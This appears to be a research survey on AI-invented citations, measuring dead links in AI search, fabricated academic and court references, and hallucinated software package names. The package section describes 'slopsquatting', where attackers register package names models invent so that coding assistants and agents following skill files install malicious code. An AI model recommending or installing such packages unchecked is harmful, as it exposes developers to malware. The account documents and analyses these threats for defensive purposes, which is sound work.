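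A third company, OtterlyAI (2026), reports far higher rates. It sells monitoring of AI search, and it followed 15 web pages that a brand had deliberately deleted. Seven AI search products kept citing the pages for weeks, and they cited one older batch for over eight months. This directly shows how search produces stale links that the model did not invent.

In a companion study of 20 million cited addresses, OtterlyAI found that 19.3% did not return a live page. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 25.1%, and Google's AI Overviews the lowest, at 12.6%. But the company counted redirects as failures (3.5% of addresses), along with pages it couldn't reach for any reason (6.4%). Only 8.7% returned a 404 or 410. That is still several times what Ahrefs and SE Ranking found, and OtterlyAI doesn't explain why. The company also gives results for all 20 million addresses in one passage but says in another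 that it has checked about a third so far, so it is unclear how many the results cover.

OtterlyAI says all of these links led to pages that were once live, while Law's title presents the same kind of error as hallucination. Neither looked for archived copies, so neither can tell how many links were stale and how many were fabricated.

### Asking for a specific article

The worst results come from a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar describe in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). They took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was easy for a conventional search engine, because they used only excerpts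 for which Google listed the original article among its first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained a fabricated or broken link. Grok 3 linked to an error page in response to 154 of 200 prompts. The other tools had this problem far less often, although Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page instead of the article.

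Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar didn't separate stale links from fabricated ones, but the articles were online and easy to find. Link rot is therefore an unlikely explanation when a tool named the right article but gave a broken link. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok often did this.

The test was harsher than ordinary use because the researchers asked for a URL in every prompt, even when the publisher had blocked the tool's crawler and the tool may have had no page to copy one from. The tools could have declined to answer, but all except Copilot rarely did. The researchers ran each query once, in February 2025, and they warn against extending the results to other models or publishers.

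### A newer model with almost no broken links

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested models as deep research agents, including GPT-5.4, which is newer than the OpenAI models above. Only 1 of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, or about 0.05%. Two models with downloadable weights did much worse, with failure rates of 19.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 16.1% for OSS-120B.

GPT-5.4's near-zero failure rate is surprisingly low, because the study counted blocked pages and timeouts as failures, and SE Ranking had received a 403 error for 9% of ChatGPT's links. The agent may have cited only pages that its software had already opened, which would exclude both invented and blocked addresses. If so, the result reflects the agent's design as much as the model. The result shows that a near-zero rate is possible, but people using ChatGPT may not get the same rate. Like all the other rates here, it comes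 from outside researchers rather than the company that makes the model.

### Why the figures differ so much

The measurements run from 0.05% to 77%:

| Source | Links | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cited but Not Verified* | GPT-5.4 as a research agent | Missing page, block or timeout | 0.05% |
| Law | Clicked in ChatGPT | Page title suggesting a 404 | 1.01% |
| Deda | Cited by ChatGPT | 404 | 1.22% |
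| Law | Cited by ChatGPT | 404 | 2.38% |
| Rao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Any error except 403, or no connection | 18.5% |
| OtterlyAI | Cited by ChatGPT | Anything except a live page, including redirects | 25.1% |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Grok 3, asked for a specific article | Error page | 77% |

The definition of failure can change a rate by a factor of two. OtterlyAI's overall figure falls from 19.3% to 8.7% if only missing pages count. The definition may also affect which model looks best. Rao and colleagues repeated their count on a fifth of the ExpertQA questions, treating only 404s as dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 9.4% to 4.9%, while GPT-5.1's rose from 8.5% to 16.0%. The smaller set of questions may account for part of this, but the paper doesn't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

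Clicked links fail less often than cited ones in Ahrefs' data. People may skip links that look doubtful, and they may never see some of the links an assistant cites. The two tests also identified missing pages differently, one by page title and the other by status code, so what people click doesn't fully explain the gap.

Whether the model searched the web strongly affects how often its links work. In SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers that Rao and colleagues cite, only 40–70% of the addresses from models without web access were valid. Models that can search don't always do so. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, analysed about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models, recorded in March and April 2025. GPT-4o fetched no page for 24% of its answers, and Gemini fetched none for 34%. Any link in such an answer would have to come from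 the model's memory. A study that averages over all answers therefore combines links from memory with links the model retrieved.

The kind of question affects both how many links an answer contains and how often they fail. In a test of six chatbots on news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found averages of 1.3 to 4.0 links per answer. At the 404 rates that SE Ranking and Ahrefs measured for ChatGPT, someone asking such questions would meet a missing page once in every 10 to 60 answers. By comparison, a single report from Google's 2025 research agent would contain about 21 dead links.

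## How often are references to papers and court cases invented?

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the works it cited and the newer GPT-4 invented 18%. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had both models write short literature reviews on 42 general topics, such as the effects of Brexit and the original purpose of Stonehenge, then searched for all 636 cited works. GPT-4 did worst on book chapters, inventing 70% of the 23 it cited.

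Walters and Wilder also found a substantive error in 43% of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24% of GPT-4's, most often in a date, volume or page number. Only about 62% of all GPT-4's references were both real and correct. Its failure rate was therefore 18% if only invented references count as failures, or about 38% if real references with errors count too. The difference matters because a reader can usually still find a real paper when the page numbers are wrong.

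### Models without search

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, ran a much larger test on 13 models, most of them released in 2025. They asked for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. They requested about 375,000 references and got 331,809 in a usable form, of which half were invalid. These are the rates for six of the models:

| Model | Invalid references |
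|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9% |

Xu and colleagues called a reference invalid if they couldn't find a closely matching title in scholarly databases or on the web. They didn't compare authors, so a real title with invented authors would count as valid. A real paper would also be marked invalid if its title was badly garbled. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed all but eight.

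The prompt made invention more likely. It told the models to supply exactly the requested number of references and not to return an empty list, so a model that could recall only six real papers had to invent four more or return too few. The prompt also named an example paper for each field. In artificial intelligence, all of Grok's references were invalid, and most were pieced together from the example papers. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use.

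Publication date also made a large difference. The models invented 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and almost 99% of those they dated to 2025, a year their training data barely covered.

Fabrication rates still vary widely among more recent models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), which also tested models without web search, reports rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time, so its rate among the answers it gave would be roughly twice as high. Declining to answer is still better than inventing a reference, but only two of the 26 models ever declined.

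The same study shows why it helps to count invented references separately from errors in real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the correct authors less than half as often, so checking only titles would have given the two models the same score.

Some newer models may invent more references per answer than older ones when they can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on mathematics problems without internet access. The newer models cited far more, so the number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs, even where the share of fakes didn't. The paper conjectures that training with search tools taught these models to cite sources routinely, and that they still do so without the tools. This seems plausible, but the paper didn't test it.

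### Why products with search do better

By comparison, Rao and colleagues classed only 3–13% of the links from search-equipped systems as fabricated. The rate is lower mainly because a model with search can copy details from a page instead of recalling them. A search product can also cite whatever pages it finds, whereas the models in these experiments had to cite scholarly papers on a set subject, however obscure. Part of the difference arises because a count of dead links leaves out invented papers whose links work.

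When Xu and colleagues turned on search together with step-by-step reasoning, the average rate hardly changed (52.7% without and 54.8% with), though GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. They take this as a sign that the models' knowledge is the fundamental limit. But they used a setting on a third-party service, which they warn may not have activated each company's own search tools, so the result is weak evidence about products in which search works.

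*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT with search available. In February and March 2026, five medical students asked the paid version 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment and checked the 2,736 references it gave. They classed 7.1% as fabricated, a category that included real studies missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 49% of the references were correct in every detail, and only 8% of the answers contained no faulty references. ChatGPT determined automatically when to search, and the students didn't record when it did, so some of the fabricated references may have been generated without a search.

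Models rarely invent anything when they are made to search for a known paper. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full bibliographic record of each. The models fabricated 1.8% of the details. About half of the records contained some fault, most often a missing detail such as an issue number or a DOI. Accuracy fell from 93% of details for famous papers to 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models searched for nearly all of them. In both studies, models with search got about half of the references wrong, but few of those references were invented.

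### How many reach print

Authors and reviewers catch some invented references before publication, so the rates in published papers are much lower. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one fabricated reference in 295 of them. The share rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last conference of that year.

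Sakai and colleagues used software to flag references whose titles it couldn't match, then checked the flagged papers by hand. Nine in ten of those papers had no fabricated reference. The software considered mainly references that mentioned arXiv (a large online archive of preprints) or the field's own conferences, so the count is a lower bound. The count includes some distorted references to real papers, because Sakai and colleagues also counted near matches with at least two key details wrong.

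*GhostCite*, by Xu and colleagues, also checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025, and found invalid references in 1.07% of them. Of the 739 invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. Sixteen papers cited one of these real works, a paper on image recognition, under a wrong title. The error probably came from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers, so a language model may not have been involved.

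The years before ChatGPT provide a useful baseline. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and the share then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, people must have caused most of the early errors. If they kept making them at the same rate, language models would account for an extra 0.7% or so of papers in 2025, well below the headline figure of 1.07%. (Some of the older untraceable references may be to internal reports that nobody outside can find.)

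In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of baseline. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers and counted only the rise in unmatched titles since before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical articles), 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, where social scientists and lawyers post working papers. From these rates they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That figure is not a count of known fakes, and it assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

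In an audit of PubMed Central published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues found a much lower rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from the same archive averaged about 51 references, so their rate of 0.27% of references implies roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. The two estimates for 2025 therefore differ by a factor of several dozen.

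The definitions explain at least part of this difference. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would miss any invented reference without one. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier didn't match it and nobody could find the title. Zhao and colleagues counted any excess of unmatched titles, which could include real works that databases were slow to list. The true figure is probably between the two, but both audits show a steep rise.

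An audit that relies on software alone can greatly overcount invented references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were "phantoms". The software had read the references from PDF files, where it often joined a DOI to the words after it and counted fragments of tables as citations. İlter then used the papers' source files, checked the doubtful cases by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). None of the 939 supposed phantoms was among them. Eleven of the 13 came from two papers.

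In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience with papers on computing education. They examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was fine and the publisher's data was wrong. Another 225 had real errors in the author list, mostly missing names. Some classification schemes would call all 225 hallucinated, but Denny and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if it contained false information and repeated searches failed to find the work. By that strict standard, the field's main conference had 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of that year's papers.

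### Invented papers with working links

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, by their most obvious fault. GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, had found the references in 53 accepted papers.

| Main fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", by John Smith and Jane Doe |
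| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A paper on power systems by nine researchers who did publish together that year, but under another title and in a different volume |
| Real identifier, wrong paper | 4 | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with the arXiv number of a different paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title for a real researcher | 1 | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability", credited to "Nanda, N." |

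The four references with a real identifier are the hardest to catch by clicking the link. The arXiv number in the "EFL" reference belongs to a well-known survey of prompting methods. A reviewer who follows the link finds a real paper on a related subject, and notices the problem only by comparing the title and authors with those in the reference. The reference would pass a reachability check, as well as an existence check that looked up only the number.

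Mismatched identifiers are more common than 4% suggests. Ansari also gave each reference a secondary fault, which was a mismatched identifier for another 29. About a third of the fabricated NeurIPS references may therefore have carried a link that opened a different paper. In Linardon and colleagues' test, most of the DOIs on GPT-4o's fabricated references had the same fault. All 4,046 fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit had an identifier that didn't match the cited work.

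The way archives number papers helps explain this. An invented serial number usually leads to somebody else's paper, whereas an invented path on a ministry's website usually leads to an error page. An arXiv identifier consists of a year, a month and a serial number, and arXiv receives thousands of papers a month, so most plausible numbers belong to a real paper. PubMed also numbers its entries serially. Bernstein and colleagues found PubMed numbers that were off by one or a few digits, and others that led to a different article in the same journal.

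Sometimes the link leads to the paper that the model distorted. Two of the 13 references that İlter classed as fabricated had the correct arXiv number of a real work. One of them added "with GPT-4" to the title of the paper *Self-Refine* and replaced its authors with invented ones. Calling this an invented reference rather than a real one with very wrong details is partly a matter of taste. İlter calls it fabricated because no such publication exists, but a reader who clicks the link would find the right research.

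Ansari also concludes more broadly that all 100 references combined several kinds of deception, but the method assigned a main and a secondary fault to every reference, so each was bound to have two. One person also did all the coding, and the categories overlap, since most fully invented references also have a plausible title.

### What conferences and archives do

Current checks let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

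Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, one of the conferences in the study by Sakai and colleagues, found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without further review. arXiv has announced bans for researchers who submit hallucinated references. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026), written by program chairs and editors, says they are developing a software-assisted check of references before papers reach reviewers. The false alarms in the audits above are a reason for caution about such software.

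A fabricated reference in a paper doesn't prove that the authors had a language model write their bibliography. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties because an author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Ansari traced a fabricated reference in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the reference from that preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves.

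### Court filings and official reports

The best-known legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the volume and page number of an unrelated real case, like the mismatched arXiv numbers at NeurIPS.

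Later filings often mix invented cases with real ones cited wrongly. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. A court-appointed official ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. Most of the cited cases were real, so looking up their names would have missed most of the problem.

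Large law firms have made the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing.

Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. That total is not a count of invented cases, because the database also includes false quotations and misrepresented cases. It can't be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors went unnoticed. Courts may notice more of their fabricated references than readers of scientific papers do, because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up every case and few readers of a paper have a similar motive.

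Consultants and governments have published invented references too. According to Ansari, Deloitte Australia refunded A$98,000 to the Australian government after outside readers found fabricated citations in a report the firm had published. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and said the changes didn't affect the findings or recommendations. In the United States, outsiders found that the published "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health (2025) cited studies that didn't exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues".

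## How often do models invent software packages, and do attackers register them?

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five language models in April 2026 and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. By November, somebody had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of the new packages carried malware.

### From an invented name to running code

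A chatbot that writes Python code sometimes includes a `pip install` command to run first, which names a package to install. If the model invented the name, the command fails unless someone else has registered a package under it. In that case, `pip` installs that person's files and reports success.

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit invented package names. The attacker asks a model many coding questions, looks up every package it recommends, and publishes malicious code under a recommended name that isn't in the registry. Another user later asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The attacker never contacts the victim and doesn't need to tamper with the model.

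The code may run before the programmer uses the package. According to the security company Koi Security, npm packages can contain scripts that run during installation without a prompt. Preparing the attack is also cheap. Churilov asked the five models almost 200,000 questions for about $1,160, and notes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

Attackers have exploited package names for years. Typosquatting relies on typing errors. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* gives the example of `crossenv`, which somebody published on npm in 2017 to catch people who wanted the popular `cross-env`.

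Dependency confusion exploits the names of real but private packages. A company may keep such a package on its own server. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public registry, a badly configured installer may choose the outsider's version. According to Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package managers, Alex Birsan got into more than 35 companies this way, including Apple and Microsoft, and published the method in 2021.

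In slopsquatting, an attacker exploits a model's mistake by registering a package name the model invented. The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the attack in 2023, but it had no catchy name until April 2025, when Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested "slopsquatting" in a discussion with Nesbitt. Nesbitt posted the word on Mastodon, where it caught on.

### The 2024 baseline

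*We Have a Package for You!* (2024), by Spracklen and colleagues, is the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. It appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

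Only 7% of the answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' January 2024 lists. Of the 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, including 205,474 distinct names.

On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they listed, and models with downloadable weights invented 21.7%. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. The models listed most of these names in reply to a direct question about packages, so the rates don't show how often a programmer would have tried to install an invented one.

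Earlier figures look much higher partly because they use a different measure, counting every answer that includes an invented package, even if its other packages are real. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado recalls a test in which GPT-3.5 recommended at least one invented package for almost 30% of 457 questions.

An attacker needs an invented package name that models will produce again. To test how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Making the models choose more predictable words didn't eliminate invented names.

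However, the test repeated each prompt word for word. Two programmers with the same problem will usually phrase it differently, so the 43% doesn't show how often they would get the same name. They may also use different models, and 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Few of the invented Python names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, while 48.6% differed by six or more. (Durnas repeats a popular breakdown into 38% blends of real names, 13% typos and 51% pure fabrications, but those figures add up to 102%, and the paper measured only how many characters differed.) Just 0.17% of the names belonged to packages that had since been deleted from PyPI. Another 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages that the models had recommended for Python.

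### Five models in April 2026

Churilov gave five newer models the same prompts, once each, and collected 199,840 answers. The figures below come from the fourth version of the paper (November 2026), which replaces the earlier ones.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
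| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by answers because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

DeepSeek V3.2, which has downloadable weights, invents package names at a rate close to that of the commercial models. In 2024, the best model with downloadable weights invented 13.6% of its package names. Churilov concludes that the gap between the two kinds has closed among leading models, which now perform about as well as the best commercial models of 2024.

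The figures for the two years are only roughly comparable. Churilov took package names from install commands and from the `import` lines in the code. Spracklen and colleagues had rejected `import` lines as unreliable and asked the models for lists instead. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. The fall from over 20% to under 5% for models with downloadable weights is probably too large for these differences to explain, but it is unclear whether commercial models have improved at all.

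Smaller models still often invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, including very small ones from Qwen and DeepSeek, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. The smallest Qwen model invented nearly half of the packages it named. People run such models on their own computers, where no company can add a check on the names.

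### Why the figures fell when Churilov rechecked them

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6–6.1%, about a quarter higher than the new ones. Churilov had compared the names with registry lists from 2025, so a package published between then and April 2026 counted as invented even though it existed when the model named it.

For the new version, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries in November 2026, by two methods and on two days. Churilov then compared the creation date of each existing package with the time of the model's answer. Churilov removed packages older than the answer from the list of invented names and kept newer ones as names that somebody had registered later.

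Another correction that Churilov made at the same time matters more. Python programmers sometimes install a package under one name and import it under another. For example, they install `scikit-image` but write `import skimage`. The code is correct, but anyone who treats `skimage` as the package name will look up the wrong thing. Across the five models combined, 57% of the mentions Churilov removed from the list were import names of real packages, 19% were packages that already existed, and another 19% were names that no registry would accept.

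Some of these errors probably remain, since the list Churilov used to match import names to packages has only about 1,157 entries. The same kind of error can inflate the rates in other studies even more. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the average rate for Python rises from 24.7% to 32.3% if modules that come with Python are counted as invented packages.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes 385 runs of coding models on a local computer, in which software flagged 179 of 823 package names as hallucinated. Half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI, and the paper calls them "squats or low-quality lookalikes". The software flagged these existing packages because their descriptions looked suspicious, which is poor evidence that anyone registered them to exploit a model's mistakes. `pil` alone accounts for 36 of the roughly 90 existing names, and programmers write `PIL` to import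 the real package Pillow.

### Names that every model invents

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An earlier version of the paper reported 127, but 26 of the Python names on that list were correct `import` lines.

The 104 shared names are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Although 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, the names that come up most often tend to be shared between models.

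The shared names are also much closer to real ones. Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a registered package's name by one character, and 81 by no more than two. The registries have grown since 2024, so near matches are more common now. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by a module's name or an informal name, and that every model learns the same mistake from them. If so, one company can't fix the problem for everyone by retraining its own model.

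Outsiders can register only some of these names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that only the organisation that owns it can use. Churilov sent the earlier list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages. PyPI's team reported that its rules left 41 of the names open to registration, and Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Together, these were well under half of the list. Nobody has repeated these checks for the corrected list.

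### How often strangers register invented names

Churilov meant to keep the list of shared names private but accidentally uploaded it to a public code repository on April 30, 2026, where it stayed until November 7. The mistake made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

Over those six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. These included 1 of the 104 names on the public list (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%), so publishing the names had no visible effect on registrations.

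Churilov planned the main comparison before looking at any registry. It matched the published names more closely, with unpublished ones of similar length and frequency that exactly four models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

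Such a small experiment could easily miss a real effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting one only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. Zero registrations out of 87 is still compatible with a true rate of around 4%, so publication might have made registration three or four times as likely without the experiment detecting it. People also downloaded the archived copy of the list only 20 times, and perhaps no attacker saw it. A list that spread widely among criminals could have a very different effect.

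Not all of the 25 registrations were attacks. npm removed one package for containing malware. Two others were empty, including one whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Some of their publishers may have chosen the name without using a model, because a plausible name that a model invents may also occur to a developer naming a new package. To separate these cases, Churilov would have needed a comparison group of plausible names that no model had suggested.

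Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers contained an invented name, and people registered 1.1% of the names within six months. If the registered names come up as often as the others, then as a rough estimate, one coding answer in 2,700 to 4,200 would point to a package that a stranger had published during that time. Most of those packages aren't known to be harmful.

This estimate leaves out every name that someone had registered before April 2026, because those count as existing packages. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own count. Churilov partly fills the gap by searching a public database of malicious packages. The five models suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware the registries later removed.

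Of these 23 names, 13 are on npm, where the registry has put harmless placeholders under them. The other ten were on PyPI, and those packages are gone. It isn't clear that anyone chose the names because models invent them. A model could also have learned such a name from its training text while the malicious package was still available.

### Two harmless field tests

Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, although no such package existed on PyPI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does have a tool called `huggingface-cli`, but it comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name and counted the downloads.

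Willison (2024) and Durnas both report 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, but says it is unclear whether generated code caused them. That doubt is reasonable, because anyone who knew the tool's name could have guessed the same command. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that Alibaba's public installation instructions for one of its projects also contained the wrong command. The test shows that many people or programs will install an unknown package because its name sounds right, and a malicious package could have spread the same way.

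In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the second case to October 17, 2025, when somebody added 47 "skills" written by a language model to a public code repository. A skill is a text file with instructions for a coding agent on how to do a particular job. At least two of these files included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, a package that didn't exist. Its name combines those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

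By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen claimed the name and published an empty package, 237 repositories contained the command, none of them a major project. Almost all were copies of the original repository, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects. The count therefore shows how far one invented name spread through copying, not how often models invented it.

Eriksen then tracked the downloads. New packages usually get 60–100 on their first day from automated scanners and mirrors, and none after that. `react-codeshift` got about 74 on the first day and then one to four a day, none of which harmed anyone. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files, which is plausible, but a download count doesn't identify who or what made the request.

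Models also invent the names of code repositories and skills. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that popular AI assistants can fetch and act on material a stranger has published under such names.

People make these mistakes without AI too. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database tool's official documentation, which gave a command for a package that nobody had published. An unclaimed package name in a set of instructions therefore doesn't prove that a model wrote them.

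### Has anyone used this against real victims?

The strongest candidate for an attack using invented package names is PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 npm packages that Koi Security reported in October 2025. The packages had more than 86,000 downloads. They looked empty, but installing one downloaded code from the attacker's server. That code collected email addresses and details of the victim's computer and build systems. Koi Security says the attacker chose names that models invent, such as `unused-imports` for the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`.

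Koi Security doesn't report asking any model for these packages. It argues from their names, which sound like something a model might suggest. It also says it found victims who had installed the packages on an AI's advice, but it doesn't identify them or explain how it knows. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports 88 more packages from the same author and also calls the campaign slopsquatting. But people shorten names too, and the paper explains many of these names as a bet that developers would leave off a prefix. Others imitated a company's private packages, which is dependency confusion.

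In March 2026 the packages' author contacted Misal and Raj and said the packages were research meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj objected that the packages collected far more information than such a test needs, carried no notice of an experiment, and came from more than 50 throwaway accounts. Still, they report that no passwords or other secrets appear to have been taken, and they softened the wording of their article. People who installed the packages had personal details copied without their consent, but nobody has shown that a model's answer led them to the packages.

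Researchers account for a large share of apparent malware. In a June 2026 broadcast, OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, said that bug bounty hunters, who are paid for finding security flaws, were behind 25–41% of the malicious packages added to one major database between October 2024 and January 2025. The labels are also unreliable. In the same broadcast, OpenSourceMalware presented a package with 168,000 downloads both as an example of a name that models invent and as a confirmed case of typosquatting.

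Durnas, whose employer sells protection against such packages, thinks slopsquatting is already happening but concedes that the attackers' intentions can't be proved. As of early February 2026, `unused-imports` was still getting 233 downloads a week, even though npm had put the name under a security hold. Some of those downloads may come from people following a model's advice, and others from old instructions or from software that lists the package as a component.

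None of these accounts documents a person or company that installed malware because a model had invented its name. Such cases may well exist undocumented, since a victim would have little reason to keep the conversation that led to the installation. The registries' logs of failed requests are better evidence, since they record the missing packages that people try to install. Nesbitt and Larson were discussing those logs when Larson coined the term. The registries have good reason to keep the logs private, because an attacker could learn from them which names to register.

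## Do attackers register web addresses that models invent?

Criminals have registered web domains that language models had already invented and used them for fake shops and login pages. Nobody has shown that the criminals got those names from a model, or that a model sent a victim to one of the sites. Most of the evidence comes from Netcraft and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies that sell protection against such sites.

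### Asking a chatbot where to log in

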